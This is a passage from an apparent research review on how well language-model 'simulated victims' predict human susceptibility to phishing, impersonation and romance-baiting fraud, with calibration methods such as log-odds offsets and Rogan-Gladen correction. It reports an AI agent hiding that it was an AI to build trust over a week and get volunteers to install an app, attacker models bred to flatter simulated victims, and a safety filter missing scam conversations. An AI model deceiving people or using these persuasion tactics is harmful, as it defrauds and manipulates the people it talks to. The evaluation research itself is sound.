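None of these researchers sent the same emails to people and to simulated targets and compared the clicks, so none directly measured whether simulated targets overrate personal detail. Such work seems rare. *SoK*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) of phishing written by language models, lists 56 core studies and describes the focus of only one as victim simulation. In the closest thing to a matched test, Claude and GPT-4o judged the emails that Heiding and colleagues had sent, but they did so as detectors rather than simulated targets.

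One reason to expect simulated targets to overrate personal detail is that it nearly always fits them. In Meta's test, the target's persona consists of facts a real attacker would look up. If the attacker model works from the same description, it can't get the person's job wrong or mention a project that ended last year. Real people notice such errors. In *Engineered Persuasion*, a third of participants' comments on personal detail were negative, usually because the detail didn't match their work. One participant, who never writes lesson plans, received a message about them. Participants also objected to the channel. One would normally look in Microsoft Teams rather than click a link to a document. A simulated target has no such routine unless the evaluator writes one into the prompt.

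A simulated target may even accept personal details that were not in its prompt. In an exchange printed in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, the attacker praised the victim's recent gadget reviews, although the victim's prompt contained no profile and therefore no reviews. The victim appreciated a suggestion "based on my expertise in tech gadgets reviews" and rated its likelihood of clicking at 7. A person who had never reviewed a gadget would have known at once that something was wrong. This is a single exchange with a small model, but the weakness could affect any target whose prompt includes little about its life.

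Simulated targets that don't click from habit can also distort the comparison between generic and personalised emails. Suppose that 3% of people click from habit whatever the email contains, and that a generic email persuades a further 1% while a personalised one persuades a further 7% (invented figures, chosen to resemble those of Czybik and colleagues). The human rates are then 4% and 10%, so personal detail makes the attack 2.5 times as effective. A simulated target that copied only the persuaded people would give rates of 1% and 7%. The difference would still be six percentage points, but the personalised email would look seven times as effective. Evaluators measuring the effect of personalisation should therefore report the difference between the rates as well as the ratio.

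A model as suspicious as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could underrate the effect of personal detail. If it rejected generic and personalised emails alike, the detail would appear to add nothing. A trusting target whose persona matches the attacker's notes is more likely to overrate the effect, and evaluators often set up their tests this way.

### Phishing bred on simulated victims

Any weakness of a simulated target becomes more important when attackers train on it. For *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, the researchers bred phishing strategies with a genetic algorithm, a method that copies natural selection. Each of 30 generations contained 15 strategies, written as instructions in plain language. Llama 3.1 8B turned each strategy into three messages, and the same model, playing the victim, reasoned about each message and rated its likelihood of clicking. The algorithm copied the three best strategies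 unchanged. It combined pairs of strategies to make nine more, and produced the last three by having the model work one of 250 psychological theories into an existing strategy. A strategy's chance of becoming a parent depended on its average rating *v*:

fitness = 1.4^v

A strategy rated 7 was thus about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 4.6.

The median rating rose from about 4.6 to 7.0 by the last generation. Early strategies relied on exclusive offers and urgency, while later ones flattered the recipient's expertise and appealed to their values and the good of society. The researchers describe the later strategies as more sophisticated, but they never tested any of the messages on people and acknowledge that the effect on real humans is uncertain.

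There are good reasons to doubt that the gain would carry over to people. Selection favours strategies that raise the rating given by the simulated victim, a model that read every word and explained its reasoning before answering. A long message with several arguments gives such a reader more reasons to click. A person glancing at a phone might stop after the first line, and would be more likely to respond to a short message about a parcel. The same model also wrote and judged the messages, so the strategies could exploit its particular biases.

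The gain could still be partly real, because flattery and shared values persuade people and some of the strategies might work well in a longer conversation. A company that already runs phishing exercises could test this by sending messages from the first and last generations to randomly chosen employees. With click rates around 5%, it would need more than 400 employees in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the click rate.

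The researchers also gave some simulated victims security education by putting advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre into their prompts, and the ratings then rose much more slowly over the 30 generations. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, training had the opposite effect. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for an email, and they went on to perform 27% more dangerous actions than the other half. In a follow-up survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Training doesn't always backfire, since Fan and colleagues' tutorial made people harder to persuade. But employees could close the company's page without reading it, whereas the simulated victim's prompt contains all the advice each time a message arrives. Such simulations therefore probably exaggerate how much written advice protects people.

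## Trust and time in relationship-based fraud

In relationship-based fraud, the victim already trusts the sender by the time the request arrives. A simulated target normally meets the attacker as a stranger and has a few turns to decide, so one would expect it to underrate this type of fraud more than any other.

An error here would matter because the losses are large. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* puts reported US losses from romance baiting at over $4 billion. In this scam, the fraudster befriends or courts someone online and then steers them to a fake investment platform, where victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fraud that exploits existing ties is also damaging. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an incident at a large public university in which attackers targeted senior staff and tried to divert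 payments to an overseas account. The incident affected only seven accounts, but staff spent more than 2,000 hours dealing with it.

### What trust adds to a request

The researchers studying romance baiting interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked into the work, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They described a scam in three stages: a first contact (often a text supposedly sent to the wrong number), weeks or months of friendly conversation, and finally the investment. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, while senior specialists handled the money.

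The long middle stage changes how the victim sees the eventual request. Daily messages become part of the victim's routine. The scammers' playbook includes small, caring instructions about meals and sleep, which get the victim used to doing as they are told. The scammer also confides an invented tragedy, which invites the victim to confide in return. Later, the fake platform pays out small withdrawals, so the victim seems to have made money already. If the victim is lonely, refusing the investment may also mean losing the person they talk to every evening.

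A fraudster who impersonates a manager can instead exploit the trust an employee already has in that manager. An employee who questions an urgent payment order risks annoying someone who has power over her job. She has also followed many similar orders before, all of them genuine.

One victim described turning down a scammer's offers of investment help for a long time and telling him that it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised, and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. He then began to talk about moving to the same city, and the victim gradually gave in. A simulation that stopped after ten turns would have recorded a careful target and a failed attack.

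If an evaluator saves time by writing in the prompt that the target has known the scammer for three weeks and is fond of him, the evaluator has assumed the trust that the attacker was supposed to win. The result would be circular, just as it would be with a persona described as always willing to help.

The right human baseline is also less obvious for this type of fraud. Insiders said they dropped people who replied rarely, had little money or kept expressing doubts. Suppose scammers contact 10,000 people, keep talking to 50 of them and get money from 15 (invented figures). The fraud works on 0.15% of the people contacted and 30% of those the scammers kept talking to. A simulated success rate of 5% would be more than 30 times the true rate by the first measure and one-sixth of it by the second. The claim that simulated targets underrate relationship-based fraud is plausible only for the second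 measure, so testing it requires simulated targets who resemble the 50 people the scammers kept.

### A week with an AI partner

The researchers tested the trust-building stage on volunteers, most of them from a university community. They excluded four who had taken part in a pilot, and ten others withdrew, which left 22. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was told to hide that it was an AI. Both kept the conversation platonic.

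The agent prepared its request over several days. On the fourth day it claimed to be ill, and on the fifth it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh, it asked the participant to download and review the app, which was harmless and available from an ordinary app store. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and gave a different reason.

About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human. The researchers call the difference significant, but that depends on how many people complied with both requests. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Chance alone would produce a split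 at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four had refused the AI, the split would be seven to one, and the probability would be about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The survey at the end of the week is stronger evidence that the AI won more trust. Participants rated the AI higher than the human partners on a combined trust score (p = 0.007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust. One called its company "almost addictive". Participants typically sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI may have done better partly because it could answer all day, while the human partners were chatting as part of their normal work duties.

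Several features of the study probably raised the AI's 46% success rate. Both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so their link to the university gave participants a reason to trust them before any relationship began. Participants also had to keep talking to them for a week. Ten people withdrew, citing lack of time or interest, and in a real scam, people who lose interest can escape. Counting these ten as people who would not have installed the app lowers the AI's success rate to 31%. Other features probably lowered the rate. A week is short for a romance scam, most participants had university degrees, and the study did not select people for loneliness.

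The study also had no group that received the request on the first day, so it can't show how much the week of conversation added. Some participants might have installed the app straight away because a member of the study team asked them to. The human partner's 18% suggests that the introduction was not enough to persuade most people, though the puzzle app may have been less appealing.

### Why 46% can't be set against 5%

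The 46% and the success rate of about 5% in Yuan and colleagues' ten-turn simulation come from tests that differ in almost every way, so they don't show that simulated targets underrate relationship-based fraud by a factor of nine. The simulated victims had to agree to something that would have meant losing money or giving up personal details if it had been real. The volunteers had to download a free app, which many people would do for a casual acquaintance. But the volunteers actually had to do it, while the simulated victims only had to agree in words.

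The attackers also differed, which can have a large effect. In the week-long study, the same 22 people complied with one partner more than twice as often as with the other, although both had seven days. Yuan and colleagues' average includes several models that hardly ever succeeded. Weaker attackers, the easier request and the longer conversation could therefore each explain some of the gap between 5% and 46%, but the data don't show how much.

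A fair comparison would run the same agent against simulated targets for seven simulated days and end with the same request. The 2026 USENIX Security version of *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports the same human results. The researchers have not published the agent's code, but they say verified researchers can ask for it, so the comparison is feasible.

The simulated target would need a memory and a daily schedule, as the agent did. Each morning, the agent's prompt was rebuilt from its backstory, instructions for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. With this memory, the agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, but participants readily accepted a simple excuse. A simulated target that can reread the entire conversation might treat the same slip as proof of fraud, while one that relies on summaries might miss it. The evaluator's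 choice of memory for the target could therefore change the success rate.

### Simulated colleagues at Enron

Simulating a relationship over time is difficult even without a fraudster. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the email traffic of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during legal proceedings. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play each of 149 employees, given a professional profile and up to 32 days of the real person's earlier correspondence.

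At first, the program let all the simulated employees check their mail every three hours. Over time they stopped starting new conversations and the traffic died away, because they had no events to write about, such as the moved meetings and newly arrived contracts that prompt real employees to write. Miao and colleagues fixed this by choosing a tenth of the employees and inserting their real emails at the original times. The traffic then continued, but the employees who were still simulated wrote too much. Miao and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too eager to reply.

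Their remedy was to control when each employee could act, using a statistical model known as a Hawkes process:

rate of activity = usual rate for that hour of the week + Σ boost × e^(−decay × time since a recent email)

The sum covers the employee's own recent emails. Someone who has just written is more likely to write again soon, but this effect fades with time. With this schedule, the error in reciprocity (the share of contacts in which both people write to each other) fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

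Both failures matter for a simulated romance scam. A target that replies to everything would always pass the scammers' screening, although many real people would drift away, so the scam would look too successful. A target with no outside life would never have a bad week at work or an empty weekend, when a real person might be most glad of a message, and this would make the scam look less successful. Running the usual dialogue for 500 turns instead of ten would not fix either problem.

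### Phishing from a colleague's account

Miao and colleagues then let attacker models take over some of the accounts and send phishing emails to coworkers. The simulated recipients saw their past correspondence with the sender and could mark the email as phishing, ignore it, click a link or download an attachment. The researchers had warned them that the sender's account might be compromised and instructed them to take particular care to avoid phishing.

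The researchers measured how well the recipients told phishing from honest mail with a score called AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen phishing email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. When the detector gives only a yes or a no, the score reduces to

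AUC = (1 + share of phishing caught − share of honest mail wrongly flagged) / 2

Attackers read past correspondence and then sent phishing emails to randomly chosen contacts. Recipients caught 66.7% of these emails. With the published false-alarm rate of 4.2%, that gives an AUC of 0.81.

| Sender's relationship to the recipient | Attacker had read past emails | AUC | Phishing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
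| Random contact | No | 0.87 (calculated) | 22% |
| Frequent contact | No | 0.874 | 21% |
| Random contact | Yes | 0.812 | 33% |
| Frequent contact | Yes | 0.734 | 49% |
| Teammate | Not stated | 0.621 | About 70% (calculated) |
| Direct manager | Not stated | 0.563 | About 80% (calculated) |
| Liaison in another unit | Not stated | 0.524 | About 90% (calculated) |
| Skip-level manager (the manager's manager) | Not stated | 0.463 | Nearly all (calculated) |

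These recipients were not too suspicious. Despite an explicit warning, they missed a third of the phishing from random contacts who had read past emails, and nearly all of the phishing from a skip-level manager. An AUC of 0.463 means that they flagged phishing slightly less often than honest emails. That result would require a false-alarm rate of at least 7.4%, but the published rate is 4.2%, so either the comparison used different honest emails or the score was computed in another way. The calculated figures in the table are therefore only rough.

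The manager's authority may not have caused the misses, because the attackers chose their own pretexts and recipients found some much easier to spot than others. In emails from frequent contacts whose correspondence the attacker had read, recipients caught every attempt to steal a password but missed more than 90% of the attempts to gather information. Attackers posing as senior managers may have asked for information or documents more often. Each row of the table covers only about 100 phishing emails from a few attackers, so differences of 10 or 15 points could be partly due to chance.

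In the first four rows, being a frequent contact gave the attacker no advantage unless the attacker had also read the past emails. The recipients apparently responded to messages that fitted their earlier correspondence and gave little or no weight to the relationship itself, which doesn't seem to be how people behave.

### A friend's name

The best-known human evidence is *Social Phishing* (2005), an experiment at Indiana University. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues used social media to identify students' friends, then sent students an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a fake site, clearly outside the university's domain, that asked for their university password. A control group received the same message from an unfamiliar sender.

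According to Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007), a blog post about the paper, 15 of the 94 students in the control group (16%) entered their details, compared with 349 of the 487 (72%) who thought a friend had written to them. These samples are large enough to rule out chance. The text was the same, so the friend's name alone made the attack about four and a half times as successful.

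Jagatic and colleagues' experiment is more than 20 years old, and students have now seen far more phishing, so both of its rates would probably be lower today. Even the lower rate, 16%, is several times the rate at which staff entered passwords in Hydari and colleagues' more recent university data. But there is no obvious reason why using a friend's name would no longer make phishing more effective.

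More recent workplace evidence is consistent with this. Bethany and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 people who worked at a university, including student workers. An email from a supervisor's supposedly compromised account was among the most effective, and in this scenario emails written by a language model worked about as well as those written by communications professionals. In a questionnaire, 34 employees who had entered their details named the sender's identity, urgency and the email's relevance to them among the main reasons. People can't always say accurately why they clicked, but these answers fit the experiment with friends.

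Bethany and colleagues also cite a study of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, which found that most attackers who had taken over an employee's account sent colleagues generic messages. These attackers still compromised a significant number of further accounts. In the Enron simulation, by contrast, a familiar sender without knowledge of past emails had no advantage.

Password theft is the closest match between the simulation and the experiment with friends. Across the first four rows of the table, attackers sent roughly 80 password-stealing emails, half of them in the name of a frequent contact, and the simulated recipients caught them all. Of the students who received such an email in a friend's name, 72% gave up their password. This is the strongest evidence that a simulated target can underrate borrowed trust, but the prompt had warned the simulated recipients that the sender's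 account might be compromised. The students had no such warning, and an employee who received it might well ignore the sender's name too. Sending the same emails again without the warning would show whether the warning or the model caused the difference.

### Giving the target a history

Miao and colleagues' results support the view that evaluators could correct much of the error by changing the test. Simulated targets given only a stranger's messages can't respond to a relationship. When the targets also had past correspondence, and the attackers used it, the same small model missed about half of the phishing from frequent contacts. A low success rate in a short dialogue between strangers is therefore poor evidence that models can't represent trust.

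However, Miao and colleagues had no human recipients, so a higher success rate isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Real Enron employees might have clicked on 10% of the same emails or on 80%. The design also removed some of the ways people protect themselves. An employee who gets a strange request from her manager can phone him or ask a colleague, and a company may require a second signature on large payments. The simulated recipients could only mark, ignore, click or download. A simulation without these checks may well overrate fraudulent payment orders.

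Simulated recipients show a related weakness against coordinated attacks. In some tests, one compromised account sent the phishing email while others sent supporting messages. The recipients had caught every password theft by a single attacker, but they missed between 32% and 59% of the coordinated ones. People also tend to believe a story when several colleagues confirm it. But unlike the simulated recipients, an employee might mention the emails to one of those colleagues in person and learn that he never wrote one.

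There is some reason to think that simulated targets would not be suspicious during the friendly stage of a romance scam. The romance-baiting study used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 week-long conversations of this kind and ran them through Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content. The filter flagged 97.6% of comparable tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, but correctly flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. It checked one message at a time and isn't a simulated target, but its failure shows that these conversations contain few of the usual warning signs. A simulated target that recognises familiar scams would probably have little to object to until the scammer brought up money.

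No one has yet run a long simulated relationship up to the request for money and compared the result with people, so how a simulated target would respond is unknown. It might recognise the fake investment immediately, even after three pleasant weeks, because the pitch is in its training data. It might also give in because nothing in the history looks suspicious and it has agreed with the scammer every day. The forum data suggest that models give too little weight to emotional appeals. If so, the first outcome is more likely, and models would underrate the scam.

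The evidence on borrowed trust is better but mixed. When their instructions warned them about familiar names, simulated recipients gave such names too little weight, yet under the same instructions they missed nearly every attack that appeared to come from a skip-level manager. To estimate how often a fake order from the chief executive would work, an evaluator should therefore give the simulated target its normal correspondence with her, leave out the warning, and let it call her office.

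## Correcting a simulated success rate for each attack type

An evaluator can try to make a simulated target more realistic, or leave it as it is and correct its success rates using results from people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these approaches in behavioural research, where researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants.

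In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related setting. In statistical calibration, they put the same questions to people and to the model, measure the difference, and adjust the simulated results by it. Heuristic validation can succeed even when the simulation is badly wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Police experts found Park and colleagues' simulated phone scams realistic, but that is also a heuristic check, and it doesn't show how much to raise or lower a success rate.

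Calibration gives a corrected success rate for each attack type, but it requires some human data. An evaluator can calibrate with an offset, known error rates, or a small human sample matched to the simulation.

### An offset for each attack type

The simplest correction assumes that a simulated target is too compliant or too suspicious by a constant amount for one attack type. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points would work badly, because a correction of −25 points would turn a simulated rate of 20% into −5%. Log-odds avoid this problem:

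log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

offset = log-odds(human rate) − log-odds(simulated rate)

Using an attack tried on both people and simulated targets, the evaluator calculates an offset, which is the log-odds of success against people minus the log-odds against simulated targets. The evaluator then adds this offset to the log-odds of later simulated results for the same attack type and converts the sum back to a percentage.

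For example, the con artist's success rate was 57% with the simulated mark and 32.4% with people. The log-odds of these rates are 0.28 and −0.74, so the offset is about −1.02. If a new attacker model later gets money from the same mark in 70% of conversations, a log-odds of 0.85, adding the offset gives −0.17, or an estimated success rate of about 46% with people. A simulated rate of 20% would become 8%.

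The 46% is not a usable estimate because the 57% and the 32.4% come from different attackers, so the offset mixes the target's bias with the difference in skill between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. If the result from the same 34 people were paired with o1's simulated rate of 27%, the new attacker's 70% would be corrected to 75%. If it were paired with the unmitigated o3-mini's 79%, the 70% would be corrected to 23%. Even if the attackers had matched, the confidence interval for the human rate (19% to 49%) would leave the corrected figure anywhere between 29% and 63%.

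The stakes also have to match, because an offset fitted with imaginary money can only predict what people do when the money is imaginary. If people kept the real money they didn't give away, and only 15% of them paid (an invented figure), the offset would be about −2.02 and the 70% would become 24%.

A single offset also works only if the target's error on the log-odds scale is the same for weak and strong attackers. For example, an overly compliant target might yield success rates of 35% for a weak attacker and 50% for a strong one, when their true rates with people are 5% and 20% (invented figures). The offset fitted on the weak attacker is −2.33, which would turn the strong attacker's 50% into 9%, less than half the true rate. Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible correction that fits a line, with both a slope and a constant, relating human results to simulated ones. An evaluator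 could do this on the log-odds scale, but would have to test several attackers on people.

Offsets suit direct requests and spear phishing better than mass phishing, where a suspicious simulated target may never fall for an attack. The log-odds of a 0% success rate are minus infinity, so no finite offset can correct it. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure to the results, but the offset then depends on how many attacks the evaluator ran. To match a human rate of 4%, the offset would be +2.1 after 100 failed attacks and +6.7 after 10,000.

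### Correcting for known error rates

An offset uses only the overall success rates. The Rogan-Gladen estimator also uses how often the simulated target is wrong about individual attacks. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

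For a simulated target, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that worked on a person and also work on that person's simulated counterpart. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of attacks that the person resisted but the counterpart falls for. The simulated success rate combines the two:

simulated rate = TPR × human rate + FPR × (1 − human rate)

Solving for the human rate gives the estimator:

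human rate = (simulated rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate. This means the simulated target must be more likely to fall for an attack that works on people than for one that doesn't work on people.

The forum judgments that Chen and colleagues collected provide error rates for a worked example, although they concern honest arguments. Half of the replies had persuaded the poster. GLM-4.7 rejected a persuasive reply in 30.9% of its judgments and accepted one in 19.1%, so its TPR was 19.1/50, or 38.2%. It accepted an unpersuasive reply in 13.4% of its judgments, so its FPR was 13.4/50, or 26.8%. The same calculation works for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

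| Model and task | TPR | FPR | Difference | Effect of a one-point change in the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38.2% | 26.8% | 11.4 points | 8.8 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84.0% | 75.2% | 8.8 points | 11.4 points |
| GPT-5.4, comparing points in reviews of scientific papers | 87.1% | 3.2% | 83.9 points | 1.2 points |

Gemini would accept about 75.2% of the replies in a new set if none had persuaded its poster, and 84.0% if all had. Human rates from 0% to 100% therefore correspond to a range of only 8.8 points in Gemini's acceptance rate. If Gemini accepts 80% of the new replies, the corrected human rate is 54.5%. At 81%, the corrected rate is 65.9%, and at 70%, the formula gives −59%.

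With 1,000 simulated trials and a simulated rate of 80%, chance alone creates a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, which the correction magnifies to 28 points. More trials reduce this margin, but Gemini's error rates are estimates too. Even when estimated from 3,016 persuasive and 3,016 unpersuasive replies, they leave a margin of about 11 points however many trials the evaluator runs, so the correction is nearly useless for a target like this.

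GLM-4.7 erred in the opposite direction from Gemini, yet its correction is almost as unstable. The estimator can remove a large bias, but it can't compensate for a simulated target that barely distinguishes attacks that work on people from attacks that don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a test of 164 pairs of points for calibration. GPT-5.4 distinguished similar pairs from dissimilar ones in that test, so the correction there is small and stable.

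Evaluators need an especially precise estimate of the FPR for mass phishing because most people resist it. Suppose an email works on 4% of people, and the simulated target has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% (invented figures). The simulated rate is then 8%, and the formula correctly returns 4%. If the evaluator had estimated the FPR at 8%, the corrected rate would have been zero.

### Many simulated trials and a few people

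Prediction-powered inference combines a large simulation with a small human sample. Each person in the sample has a simulated counterpart with the same description, and both receive the same attack. The evaluator also runs the attack on many more simulated targets:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate in the large run − simulated rate among the counterparts)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the formula does not use the simulation. At 1, it takes the rate from the large run and removes the average error measured on the counterparts.

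In an invented example, 30% of 200 people comply with a request, compared with 55% of their simulated counterparts and 57% of 10,000 other simulated targets. The simulation overstates the 200 people's compliance by 25 points, so with λ = 1 the corrected rate is 57 − 25 = 32%. This is two points above the 30% observed because the 10,000 simulated targets complied more often than the 200 counterparts, which suggests that the 200 people were slightly less susceptible than the population.

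The correction removes the bias on average, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the confidence interval. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance as

variance = λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n

where *N* is the number of simulated targets in the large run and *n* is the number of people. A large run makes the first term tiny. The second term is smaller than the variance of the human sample alone only if the counterparts tend to comply when their own human originals do.

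The 200 people alone would give a margin of error of about 6.4 points. With λ = 1, the margin would be narrower only if at most one of the 60 people who complied had a counterpart that refused. If the counterparts' decisions were unrelated to the people's, the margin would widen to about 9 points. Evaluators can avoid this widening by choosing the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. The estimate is then about as precise as one from *n* / (1 − r²) people alone, where *n* is the number of people sampled and *r* is the correlation between their decisions and their counterparts'.

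| Correlation | What 200 people are worth with unlimited simulated trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 people |
| 0.3 | 220 people |
| 0.5 | 267 people |
| 0.8 | 556 people |

The forum judgments of GLM-4.7 and Gemini correlated with the posters' decisions at only 0.11 to 0.12, so adding either model's judgments to data from 100 posters would give an estimate about as precise as one from 101 posters alone. A large bias also limits the possible correlation. If 30% of people and 55% of their simulated counterparts comply, the correlation can't exceed about 0.59, even if the counterpart of every person who complied also complied.

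Published gains from this correction are modest. Krsteski and colleagues simulated answers to three survey questions on diet, living standards and politics, and corrected them with 100 human answers. The uncorrected simulations missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With λ = 1, the correction reduced the error but left the estimates less precise than those from the 100 people alone, a loss equivalent to dropping a third or more of them. With the best λ, the remaining error was about 3% to 5%, and the correction added the equivalent of 1 to 7 people to the sample on average, or 14 in the best case. Hullman and colleagues report a similar gain from a study of moral dilemmas, in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. They ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure the bias might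 be just as happy using that data alone.

For mass phishing, running more human trials is usually better than correcting a simulated rate, because a company that already sends test emails to its staff can include another thousand employees at almost no cost. Correction is more useful when each human trial is expensive. A study of relationship-based fraud, for example, may need each volunteer to chat for a week. A 14% gain in effective sample size would then give 88 volunteers the precision of 100. This assumes that a simulated relationship predicts who gives in, which nobody has tested.

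The volunteers and the simulated targets must also represent the same population, and the developer must not have trained the model on the volunteers' answers. If the volunteers know that a scam may be coming, the corrected rate describes people who have also been warned.

### Making the target more realistic

A more realistic target can make these corrections more precise, because its decisions correlate more closely with people's. But according to Hullman and colleagues, such repairs alone "do not provide a basis for valid inference". Each repair below addresses a particular error, and none has yet made a simulated success rate match the human rate for the same attack.

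Mixing honest emails into the simulated inbox should help most with mass phishing, because it removes the hint that every message is a scam. In the Enron simulation, Miao and colleagues included about one phishing email for every 12 or 13 honest ones. That let them measure false alarms, but they didn't run the same test without the honest emails, so their results don't show how much the mixture changed the recipients' behaviour. Phishing was also still far more common than in most real inboxes.

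Simulating limited attention should help correct the rates for mass phishing and some spear phishing. *Many phish in the 𝒞*, a 2022 paper on security behaviour, argues that people act automatically on a spear-phishing email with the right context, without evaluating it critically. Researchers can put human participants under mental load by adding a second task. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020) gave 50 students a rail-control task as well as a phishing-detection task. However, a second task in a prompt doesn't tire a language model. It might work better to show the model only the sender's name, the subject and the first line, and make it choose whether to click, ignore the email or read on. There seems to be no evidence yet that either method reproduces human lapses.

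Memory of past contact is meant for relationship-based fraud, especially impersonation of a colleague. In Miao and colleagues' simulation, most of the attackers' advantage from earlier correspondence came from the first few emails. For frequent contacts, reading one email lowered the AUC from 0.874 to 0.776 and reading five lowered it to 0.731, but reading 20 made no further difference. More memory also didn't always make the simulated employees more realistic. In an early version of the simulation, extending the employees' own history from one day to 32 brought the number of contacts per person closer to the real figures, but it raised the error in reciprocity from 0.28 to 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a randomly rewired network.

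A varied simulated population should help with mass phishing, where a few unusually susceptible people make up many of the victims, and with spear phishing, where the details have to fit the recipient. Writing more personas may not provide that variety. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated answers varied less than human ones, and others in which personas were caricatures of the groups they represented. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, cite work in which different models responded significantly differently to the same persona description. Richer descriptions also helped little in Krsteski and colleagues' surveys, where basing personas on each person's earlier answers reduced the average error only from 56% to 51%.

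### Models of how people remember emails

Cognitive scientists have taken another route, with models of phishing decisions that they built to reproduce human mistakes. Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues use instance-based learning, in which a person judges a new email by remembering similar ones:

expected value of clicking = Σ (weight of a memory × how clicking turned out that time)

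Each memory of a past email has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight is higher if the old email resembles the new one, if it is recent, or if the person has had many like it. Suppose an employee has opened four genuine parcel notices this week and remembers one fake from last year. If the genuine notices carry 95% of the weight, she will probably click on the next fake, even if she did well in a security course. Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues (2019) used such a model to show how people who are usually safe can fall for phishing in certain circumstances.

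Unlike most simulated targets, instance-based models have a record of predicting what people do. Cranford, Singh and colleagues (2021) report that their model predicted behaviour in two phishing studies, one of them on how often trainees should see phishing emails. A University of Washington thesis, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning*, found that the predictions were better when participants decided quickly. Instance-based models are therefore a promising way to correct simulated success rates for mass phishing, where quick decisions matter most.

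A language model could supply the measure of similarity between emails that the cognitive model lacks, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kuikel (2025), in *Phishibl*, found that open language models' numerical representations of emails matched human decisions less well than those from latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on which words occur together. Another Washington thesis, *Evaluating text representations in cognitive models of human decision making*, found that an email's inferred intent, sentiment and tone predicted decisions better than its full text did. These features also worked better for people who behaved unlike the majority. This may be because people remember that a message asked them to confirm a delivery but forget its wording.

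However, participants in this research usually know they are judging emails. *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making* uses a task in which participants say whether each email is safe or dangerous, how confident they are and what they would do. A model fitted to their answers may therefore respond like someone who has been warned. It also predicts a reaction to a single email, so it can't yet simulate the victim of a long conversation or a romance scam.

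### Why a correction may not carry over

A correction fitted on one attack type can make the results for another type worse. In the forum data, replies that combined reason, emotion and credibility persuaded the models 65.9% of the time and people 57.1% of the time, which gives a log-odds offset of −0.37. Purely emotional replies persuaded the models 24.3% of the time and people 41.7% of the time. Applying the same offset to these replies would lower the models' rate to 18%, when it should rise toward the human rate. An evaluator who fitted an offset on direct requests and used it for romance scams could make the same mistake.

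Each new target model also needs its own correction, since GPT-4o-mini was harder to persuade than people in the forum study and GPT-5.5 was easier. Correcting one model's results with another model's error rates could give a human rate that is wrong but believable. The error would be obvious only when the mismatch is extreme. For example, Gemini accepted 79.6% of the replies, and correcting that figure with GLM-4.7's error rates would put the human rate at 463%.

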